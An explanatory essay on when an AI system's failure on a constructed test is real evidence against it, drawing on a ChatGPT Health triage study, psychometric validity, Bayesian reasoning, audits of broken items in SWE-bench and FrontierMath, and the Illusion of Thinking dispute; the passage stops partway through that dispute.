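# When an AI system's failure on a constructed test should count against it

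## What a failed test is evidence of

Much of what people know about the abilities of AI systems comes from constructed tests, which are tasks that evaluators design to reveal an ability or a tendency, as opposed to observations of ordinary use. The most common kind is the benchmark, which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines as a combination of test datasets and metrics that researchers share to compare models. Developers use benchmark scores to market their models, and regulators use them under the EU's AI Act to help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk.

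An AI system can fail a constructed test because it lacks the ability being tested. It can also fail because the answer key is wrong, the instructions ask for something irrelevant, or the software that collects its answers garbles them. A failure caused by the test's design, running or grading is an artifact. Psychologists and educators have long had to distinguish artifacts from real inability, and most of the tools for doing so come from their fields.

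### Sixty-four emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public. A month later Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a stress test of its triage, or advice on how urgently a patient needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 short case descriptions, or vignettes. The researchers ran each one in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to answer each version with one letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now.

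For four of the vignettes, the physicians who set the answer key accepted only D. ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of its 64 responses to those vignettes (51.6%). The authors concluded that tools of this kind should be shown to be safe in emergencies before wide public release.

Someone might cite 33 wrong letters as evidence that ChatGPT Health cannot recognize an emergency, that it recognizes emergencies unreliably, that it is worse at this than a rival, or that it is unsafe to offer to the public. The strength of this evidence differs considerably from one claim to another.

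The study's own results cast doubt on the claim that the system cannot recognize emergencies. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, Ramaswamy's team found no under-triage (advice less urgent than the case required) in 128 responses. The four vignettes the system failed covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma alone accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The team interprets the results more narrowly, and more plausibly, as showing that the system recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness will develop.

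The relevant evidence that ChatGPT Health is unreliable comes from the vignette of the ketoacidosis patient with laboratory results. The symptoms and blood values were identical in all 16 versions, but ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in only 11. That inconsistency counts against it, whatever it knows about ketoacidosis. The asthma errors seem different because ChatGPT Health gave the less urgent answer in 28 of 32 responses, which suggests that it applied a fairly consistent standard that differs from the physicians'.

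The study tested only one product, so it can establish nothing about rivals. Ranking products requires a study like *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which asked three chatbots the same respiratory questions. Under-triage occurred in 4 of 50 high-risk responses for ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1. A flawed test can still rank systems correctly if the flaw hurts all of them equally, but flaws often hurt some systems more than others.

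For safety, a failure counts against deployment if the conditions that caused it will also occur in use, because knowledge that a system fails to apply doesn't help the patient. It counts for less if those conditions occur only in the test. For example, people at home don't require a chatbot to reply with a single letter. Ramaswamy and colleagues list this format among their study's limitations because it could not capture the hedged advice that an open conversation might bring out.

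A failure is evidence for or against a stated claim, so the same result can be a fair measure of one thing and an unfair measure of another. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that much evaluation of deployed systems fails because people collect observations for one purpose and then treat them as evidence for a different claim.

### Competence, performance and irrelevant difficulty

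A test is meant to measure a construct, an unobservable trait, which in the triage study is judgment of medical urgency. *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the term from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. An artifact can enter at the item, in the harness or in the grading. An item is a single question or task within a test, such as one vignette in the triage study. The harness is the program that builds the prompt, supplies any memory and tools, and processes the model's answer. Grading turns that answer into a score.

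Linguistics has a standard source for the idea that someone can fail at a task despite having the underlying ability. Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of language on an actual occasion. Recordings of ordinary talk are full of false starts and abandoned sentences, but no linguist concludes from them that the speakers don't know the language. Chomsky argued that performance directly reflects competence only for an idealized speaker who is unaffected by "grammatically irrelevant conditions" such as limited memory and distraction.

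*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies the distinction to AI. So does *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, which also repeats the psychologist Chaz Firestone's advice to respect the distinction when comparing people with machines. One of the textbook's examples is the false-belief test, which checks whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A model trained only to continue text may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the correct continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. Evaluators usually use the term capability for what a system can do under suitable conditions, and contrast it with propensity, which is what the system tends to do when it has several options.

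The triage errors may reflect propensity more than they first appear to. Where the physicians had accepted either C or D, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent letter 72.7% of the time. In the asthma case, its written explanations named the warning sign, slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood, and then gave reasons to discount it. A system that identifies the danger but tends to recommend waiting needs a different fix from one that misses the danger.

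Chomsky's distinction doesn't specify which conditions are irrelevant. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) offers a way to identify them. It treats validity as a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test itself, and describes two threats to it. A test can be too narrow for the construct it is meant to measure, as four vignettes on two diseases are too narrow for "emergencies". Its scores can also differ because of something other than the construct, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. Messick divides this into irrelevant difficulty, which makes scores too low, and irrelevant easiness, which makes them too high.

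Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge written in needlessly hard prose. Poor readers get low marks that understate what they know. But if an employer uses the same test to predict who will do well in a job that requires both subject knowledge and reading skill, the hard prose is part of what the test should measure, and the same low marks are valid. Their validity depends on the claim they are used to support. Messick admits that people will disagree about what counts as irrelevant. For example, skill in communicating mathematics seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers adopted as a standard.

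### How much a failure should move an opinion

Under Bayes' rule, a failed test is evidence that a system lacks an ability if failure is more likely without the ability than with it. The strength of the evidence is the ratio P(fail | lacks the ability) / P(fail | has the ability). If the ratio is 1, the failure is no evidence either way. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more the failure counts against the system.

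Suppose an evaluator is 70% confident that a system has some ability, and knows that systems without it fail the test 95% of the time. Of 1,000 such systems, 700 would have the ability and 300 would not. On a well-designed test, systems with the ability fail 10% of the time, which makes 70 failures among them and 285 among the rest. Only 70 of the 355 failures, about 20%, come from systems with the ability, so a failure should lower the evaluator's confidence to about 20%. On a poorly designed test, where systems with the ability fail 80% of the time, they account for 560 of 845 failures, and the evaluator who sees a failure should remain about 66% confident.

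| | Clean test (able systems fail 10%) | Clumsy test (able systems fail 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for a failure | 9.5 | about 1.2 |
| Confidence in the ability before the test | 70% | 70% |
| After a failure | about 20% | about 66% |
| After a pass | about 98% | about 90% |

A system without the ability has a 95% chance of failing in both columns, so the difference in what a failure shows comes from how often a system with the ability would fail. Someone who concludes that a system lacks the ability because a system without it would surely fail is using only the first number. The last row shows that passing a clumsy test can still be good evidence of the ability, even when failing it is almost no evidence against it.

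Evaluators cannot get P(fail | has the ability) from the test result alone. They have to estimate it, for instance by testing a system already shown by other means to have the ability. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, suggest a control that contains only the suspected obstacle. Their example is JSON, a data format that many benchmarks require. A model that writes JSON badly can look incapable of many kinds of tasks, and a separate test of JSON writing would reveal the problem.

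Repeated failures are weaker evidence when they share a cause. Ten independent failures on the clumsy test would lower the evaluator's confidence from 70% to about 30%. But if one awkward answer format caused all ten, the last nine would add almost no evidence.

That point is central to Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*. They argue that a benchmark score is an inference, although people report it as a measurement, and that the inference presupposes some theory of what being capable means. Most benchmarks tacitly adopt classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century. It treats a score as true ability plus random error, so that averaging over enough questions cancels the error. For people this is a tolerable assumption. The errors of AI systems shift systematically with phrasing, with settings and with whatever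 else is in the prompt, so a more realistic equation reads:

score = ability + shift from wording + shift from settings + shift from context + random error

Adding questions shrinks only the last term. To separate the wording shift from ability, an evaluator has to ask each question in several wordings and assume that the shifts average to zero over all the natural ways of asking it. Benchmarks usually give each question one wording, often from the same small group of writers.

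Jo and Wilson set out four other theories. Item response theory estimates a system's hidden ability from its right and wrong answers and the difficulty of each question. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills, and for each item they define a slip probability (failing with all the required skills) and a guess probability (passing without them). In the arithmetic above, P(fail | has the ability) is the slip probability, and P(fail | lacks the ability) is one minus the guess probability. A fourth theory links the skills in a network, where mastery of one depends on another, and a fifth adds response time.

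What a failure means depends on the theory used to interpret it. If an item requires both addition and subtraction, a wrong answer is evidence of weakness in at least one of them but doesn't show which. Jo and Wilson ran seven small open models on eight tasks, including movie recommendation, on which the models did poorly. The skill-list analysis could account for this only by rating the models lower on social reasoning. The network analysis used the same answers but included a further skill, world knowledge, and attributed much of the poor performance to that.

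Jo and Wilson discuss the objection that engineers mostly need a quick number to guide their work. That seems right for a developer choosing between two versions of a model, but wrong once someone quotes the number as proof of what AI can't do. A harder problem is that Jo and Wilson decline to call any of the theories correct, so two evaluators who disagree about a failure may go on to disagree about the map of skills. Their framework makes the assumption explicit, but experiments still have to test it.

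### When an excuse is always available

Anyone who wants to defend a system can say after every failure that the prompt was odd or the format unnatural, so a system with the ability would have failed too. If they can raise P(fail | has the ability) whenever it is convenient, no failure will count as evidence that the system lacks the ability.

An excuse for a failed test should be treated as a hypothesis and tested by what it predicts. If the answer format caused the failure, the same system should pass when given the same content in another format. If it fails again, the format no longer excuses the failure.

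Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether the answer format affected the triage result. They had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their first study, they wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times per format. When forced to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 picked the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it all 25 times when they answered in prose. Two Claude models recommended it all 25 times in both formats, so a ranking based on letter choices would have put Claude far ahead of Gemini, even though both always recommended the emergency department in prose.

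An early version of the paper concluded that format, not capability, caused the failures. The team then ran the original study's 60 vignettes through six models. If format were the cause in general, removing the answer instructions should have reduced under-triage on the four emergencies, but under-triage rose from 17% to 35%. It reached 50% when the researchers also rewrote the cases as a patient would write them, and fell to 21% when they required a single-letter reply to those same rewritten messages. They withdrew the general claim and said so in the paper.

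The 50% also calls for caution, because some of the rise may be an artifact of grading. All of those low grades were Cs, and the typical answer told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading came back high. The two AI graders were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies. The models may also have given different advice in prose, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate the two explanations. A companion paper, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), reports that multiple choice helped some open models and hurt a smaller one. Shuffling which letter stood for which answer returned the smaller model to its free-text accuracy, which is good evidence that the letters had caused the drop.

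Changing the format did not fix the failure on one item, the asthma case described by symptoms alone. The six models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt and in 2 of 12 with the rewritten message and a forced letter, and they did no better in prose. The remaining possibility is that the answer key is too strict. The physician who audited the replication disagreed with the key on asthma, but one opinion doesn't settle the question, and the three physicians behind the original key had worked from published guidelines and agreed closely with one another. If the key is too strict, a fresh panel of emergency doctors who had not seen the models' answers would often choose C.

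Passing the removal test is also not quite enough, as a puzzle from early 2026 shows. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 meters away. Should they walk or drive? *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a Mastodon post whose author tried it on four chatbots and got "walk" from all of them, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" as an immediate answer, without reasoning first. Six gave "walk" the higher probability in every phrasing. When the researchers hid, neutralized or contradicted the distance, every model shifted toward "drive".

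So the short distance did pull the models toward the wrong answer. That excuses them only if the distance lies outside what the test is meant to measure, which depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the models don't know a car wash requires a car, the distance is a distraction that hides what they know. But it is no excuse if the claim is that they miss an unstated requirement when a surface cue points the other way, because resisting the cue is then the ability under test, and saying the distance misled them only describes the failure.

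The difference between "it can't do this" and "it does this unreliably" is even clearer with Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the model answered the car wash question correctly in 20 of 20 trials, and then in 100 of 100, when the prompt contained only a short scheme for structured reasoning. When that scheme was inside two longer prompts of the kind used in products, the model answered correctly in 6 of 20 trials with one and 0 of 20 with the other. The first claim looks untenable, unless the scheme itself supplied the missing step, and the second is well supported. For a company that ships the prompt with no correct answers, that result matters most.

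### Passing for the wrong reason

A pass can also be an artifact of the test. Messick's "irrelevant easiness" includes stray clues in a question and passages the test-taker already knows. It raises the guess probability, which is the chance that a system without the ability passes. If that chance were 50% instead of 5% on the clean test, a pass would raise the evaluator's confidence only from 70% to about 81%.

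In the car wash trials, for example, Sonnet 4.6 gave six correct answers with one of the longer prompts, but a text-matching program detected only two that also mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash. A whole benchmark can have the same problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models, and finds that the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, ranks them more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. A high accuracy score on BBQ may therefore reflect a model's reasoning ability more than its fairness.

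The removal test can be applied to successes too. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Keyon Vafa's team on models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, as if they had learned the street map. When the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, performance collapsed. The map they reconstructed from the models' predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers.

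## Tests with wrong answers, impossible tasks or faulty grading

An item is broken if the grader marks a correct response wrong, or if no correct response exists. Failing such an item is not evidence for or against the system. The remedy is to find the broken items, drop them and recount, but benchmark builders have repeatedly underestimated how many they have.

### How an item breaks

The simplest fault is a wrong answer key. Specialists dispute some of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, just as one physician disputed the triage key on asthma. Other items have no right answer, like the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles that researchers gave to reasoning models.

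Faults in coding benchmarks are less obvious. SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The model receives a bug report and the code as it stood before the repair. SWE-bench then runs hidden tests on the model's repair. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the rest check that the repair broke nothing else. Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular repair, often after a long discussion that the model isn't given, so the tests may reject other valid repairs.

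Some tests are too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make Pylint's diagrams show the types that programmers have declared for their variables. The original fix included a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, but the bug report doesn't mention it. A model can therefore fix the bug and still fail with an import error because it gave its own helper a different name.

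An underspecified prompt leaves out something that the tests require. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, concerns a function that finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The prompt describes only one bug, which is that the function misses the root x = 0 when p divides a. The original repair also fixed two other bugs, and the hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

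A vague test item is broken only when no amount of reading would reveal what it requires. A programmer can often work out what a short bug report means by reading the surrounding code. If the test is used to support a claim about real software work, failure to do the same should count against the model.

Misleading prompts are worse, because they encourage behavior that fails the tests. A task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn comes close to this, though OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as a case of overly specific tests. A user complains that the library ignores a setting called `copy`. The natural fix is to make the setting work, but the hidden test passes only if the code warns that the setting is unused and will be removed, in the exact words the maintainers later agreed on.

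Tests can also be too weak to catch wrong answers. Codeforces, a programming contest site, guards against this by letting users attack one another's solutions with awkward inputs and adding every successful attack to the final tests. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor describes a benchmark by olympiad medalists whose public version replaced the Codeforces tests with others that let some incorrect solutions pass.

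### Why the best models suffer most

Let b be the share of items that are broken and a the model's accuracy on the sound ones. Suppose for now that the model fails every broken item. Its failures then come from two places: the broken items, which make up b of the test, and the sound items it gets wrong, which make up (1 − b)(1 − a). The share of its failures that fall on broken items is therefore

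b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − a))

If 50 of a test's 1,000 items are broken, b is 5%. A model that gets half of the 950 sound items right fails 475 of them plus the 50 broken ones, so broken items account for about 10% of its failures. A model that gets 95% of the sound items right fails only 47 or 48 of them plus the same 50, so broken items account for 51% of its failures.

| Accuracy on sound items | 5% of items broken | 16% broken | 30% broken |
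|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 28% | 46% |
| 80% | 21% | 49% | 68% |
| 95% | 51% | 79% | 90% |
| 99% | 84% | 95% | 98% |

The better the model, the less a remaining failure shows about it. A test's error rate that mattered little when models were weak can come to explain most of the remaining failures. The denominator of the formula is the model's overall failure rate, so the calculation is just the share of broken items divided by the share of items the model failed.

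### Two audits of coding benchmarks

OpenAI cleaned up SWE-bench in 2024 and later gave up on it. For the cleanup, 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers labeled each task, and OpenAI rejected it if any of them reported a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks to make SWE-bench Verified, on which GPT-4o scored 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original.

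Scores might have risen only because the remaining tasks were easier. OpenAI checked this by comparing tasks of similar estimated difficulty, and scores still rose, most clearly among the easier tasks. This supports the view that the screening removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones. It also removed some possible tasks. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark, but would have scored roughly 10% or 11% if it had solved a third of the tasks that were kept and none of the rejected ones. OpenAI describes the filter as probably overzealous.

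The screening for SWE-bench Verified was still not strict enough. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Of these, 49 had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for things the prompt left out, and 7 had other problems.

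The 59.4% doesn't describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model often failed. Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 of the 500 tasks. If it failed all 82 faulty ones, they would make up 86% of its failures. The true share is probably lower, because models do pass some tasks that look impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the prompt did not ask for. The model's written reasoning traced the parameter to around Django 4.1, evidently from release history it had learned in training. If a model scoring 80.9% passed 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, the other 51 would still be just over half of its failures. In either case,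 the 19% of tasks it failed can't be treated as a list of things models can't do. The 31 passes are also poor evidence of programming skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the recommendation lasted five months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

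OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter read the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code ran the tests, inspected the files and looked at how models had failed. They repeated this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, forming an opinion from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

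These percentages can't be used in the formula unadjusted, because both include tasks whose tests are too weak, which causes undeserved passes. Weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Without those tasks, the share of Pro's tasks with faults that could make a good solution fail is about 25% by the engineers' count and 23% by the agent review's.

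The top score was 80.3%, but no model could score above about 75% if a quarter of the tasks were impossible. Models must therefore be passing at least some of the tasks that the reviewers called broken. This can happen because these audits count a task as broken if a good solution can fail, even if other solutions pass. Memorization may explain some of the passes, and Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 attached a warning about it to the model's Pro score. Models may also guess the name or behavior that the tests require.

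### FrontierMath: wrong level, right order

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, built it with funding from OpenAI. A model submits its answer as a short Python function, and a script checks the result against the answer key.

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20, even though expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem before release. No model they tested solved more than 2% of the problems, so even a much higher error rate would not have changed their conclusion. If 42% of the problems had been impossible, a model that solved 2% of the full set would still have solved under 4% of the sound ones.

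In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the estimate of how many problems were out of reach depended heavily on the error rate. The article pooled every run Epoch AI had on file and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It extrapolated that repeated runs might raise this to 70% at most. It then allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which it considered cautious, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach. As a check, the author ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had solved. It solved none, but a problem with a wrong answer key would also have shown 100 failures.

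In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The number rose after people checked the results. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. If 42% replaces 10% in the earlier subtraction, no problems are left beyond the models' reach. The 70% and 42% add up to more than 100%, so either the 70% was too high or models had solved some of the faulty problems as written.

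Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) confirms that the corrections raised scores across the board, while the ranking of the models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 came first on the new version, with 87% on the three lower tiers of difficulty and 88% on the hardest. A model that good would have scored about 50% on the old version if it failed every faulty problem. That score would have badly understated what AI could do in mathematics, although the old ranking would still have been a roughly correct guide to which model was best.

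If every model fails every broken item, each model's score is its accuracy on the sound items multiplied by 1 − b, where b is the fraction of items that are broken. Multiplying by the same factor lowers all the scores and narrows the gaps between them, but it can't change their order.

Broken items can change the ranking when some models do better on them than others. Suppose 20% of a benchmark is broken. One model gets 85% of the sound items right and fails all the broken ones, for a score of 68%. A weaker model gets 80% of the sound items right but has seen parts of the benchmark in training and passes 30% of the broken ones. It scores 70% and ranks higher. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that flawed items can promote weaker models and penalize better ones in this way. The risk seems higher for SWE-bench, whose tasks and solutions are public, than for FrontierMath, whose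 problems are mostly private. OpenAI found that models which had seen a task in training were more likely to pass it, because they knew details the prompt left out. So the stable FrontierMath ranking is reassuring about FrontierMath, but a coding leaderboard would need its own check.

### Auditors with a stake in the score

OpenAI audits benchmarks that rank its own models. A company in that position gains whenever it decides that a task its model failed was unfair, and it can retire a benchmark on which a rival is ahead. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and owns 300 of its questions.

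The findings don't look self-serving. OpenAI reported that its own GPT-5.2 had memorized solutions, and it reversed its own advice after the Pro audit. Epoch AI, which has no model to sell, found an even higher error rate in a benchmark it had built itself.

Still, outsiders should be able to check the audits. In 2024 OpenAI released its developers' labels for every task they had screened. Ganhotra complains that for the 2026 audits OpenAI published the findings but not the label for each task, so nobody else can drop the broken tasks and recompute the scores. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with a record of its audits and, where part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, a separate score for that part. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* goes further, proposing that nonprofit auditors check every benchmark score in a model release. These auditors would get money from several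 sources and have no company on their boards. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced an Epoch AI program called Benchmark Reviews, which audits AI benchmarks and publishes verdicts on their quality.

These audits also start from failures, a weakness that independence would not fix. Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 tasks, but 100 of its 200 failures were unfair and 60 of its passes were undeserved. Its correct score is 840. An auditor who examines only the failures will find the 100, miss the 60 and report 900. The SWE-bench Verified audit had this design, so it could only raise scores. The Pro audit did catch weak tests, but its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and only the tasks it flagged were reviewed closely. More undeserved passes may remain among the 445 tasks it did not flag. To find out what a model's score should have been, an auditor has to sample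 tasks at random from both its passes and its failures.

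## Demands a test adds to the ability it is meant to measure

A test item can have a correct answer key and a careful grader and still require more than the ability it is meant to measure. Any extra requirement, such as a long output or a special answer format, is an added demand. Developmental psychologists know this problem well, because a child who has the ability being tested may still fail a task by misunderstanding the question or forgetting part of the story.

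Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use arithmetic to distinguish added demands from ordinary difficulty. Bigger numbers make a test harder, but the extra difficulty is still arithmetic. Turning the same sums into word problems makes the test depend on reading too. A test with fewer added demands therefore measures the intended ability more directly, though it isn't always easier.

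An evaluator can check whether an added demand caused a failure by varying the demand while holding the construct fixed, as Fraile Navarro's team did with the triage letters. The evaluator first has to notice the demand, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns that tasks people find trivial may not be trivial for a model. One example is counting, which some letter puzzles require on top of the analogy they are supposed to test.

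### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To test whether it has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are". Alternatively, the researcher can put the phrase in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. The model then has to interpret a question and report on its own predictions, which is an added demand if the test is meant to measure grammar.

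Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions in a prompt. They tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on tasks ranging from predicting a word to choosing the better of two sentences. Reading the probabilities generally gave results at least as good as asking. The further a question was from plain next-word prediction, the less the answers matched the probabilities. Linguists had already prompted GPT-3 for grammar judgments and concluded that it lacked understanding of even common words. Hu and Levy replied that such failures are not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammar.

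A year later Hu and Frank studied which models these demands affect most, using 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). On two reasoning tasks they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose from a fixed set. On two language tasks they compared asking the model a question with reading the probabilities it assigned. The gap in performance between the more and less demanding versions was larger for smaller models, and this difference was statistically significant on three of the four tasks. The gap also shrank as one model, OLMo 7B, was trained. Added demands therefore seem to affect the weakest models most, unlike broken test items, which most distort the scores of the best models.

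The fourth task shows how a less demanding test can overstate a model's ability. It used trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, and a model passed the fixed-choice version if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Small models passed by a small margin, but they gave a much higher probability to some third answer that wasn't one of the choices.

These models are weak by current standards, and companies now often hide the probabilities of their best models. But newer work has the same difficulty. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 17 open models 192 versions of the false-belief test. In each story, one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. The first character is away during the move in the false-belief versions and sees it in the true-belief versions.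 The final sentence either states a belief ("John thinks the wine is in the...") or describes an action ("John goes to get the wine from the..."), and the researchers compared the models' probabilities for the two locations.

Stating the belief with the word "thinks" seems to remove a demand, since the model no longer has to work out that the action depends on a belief, but it can also lower overall accuracy. For the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, at the end of its first stage of training, "thinks" raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 54% to 94% but lowered it on true-belief stories from 90% to 19%. Average accuracy across both kinds of story fell from 72% to 56%, when guessing would give 50%.

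Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people tend to say "thinks" when a belief may be wrong, so the word pushes a model toward the location where the object isn't. As evidence, they isolated the change that "thinks" makes to the internal activity of a smaller OLMo model and added it when the model processed the "goes to get" stories. Accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones. An evaluator who had run only the false-belief stories would have concluded that the new wording uncovered a hidden ability. A change that removes a demand should also help on items where the correct answer is the opposite. Even with that control, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) describes considerable debate about whether the test measures what researchers want it to in language models.

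### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute about added demands began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of N disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player must first move the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, then move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the other N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the length of the shortest solution and adds one move, so N disks take 2^N − 1 moves. That is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

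In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds only a few people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap places along a line, and Blocks World, which involves restacking blocks.

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Shojaee's team took 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and let Claude and DeepSeek write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments). A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move meant failure. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving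 skills that generalize.

A model may fail to produce a correct list of moves because it cannot find the method, because it cannot carry the method out at length, or because it declines to write everything out, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

| If the model... | Its list of moves should... | Supplying the method should... | Asking for a few moves at a time should... |
|---|---|---|---|
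| cannot find the method | go wrong | help | make little difference |
| cannot carry it out at length | start well, then go wrong | make little difference | help if long outputs cause the errors |
| declines to write it out | stop short, without illegal moves | make little difference | help |

### Objections and replies

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the lists of moves were too long to write. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, while a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 and doesn't. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges with the corrected estimate that the collapse came well before the limit.

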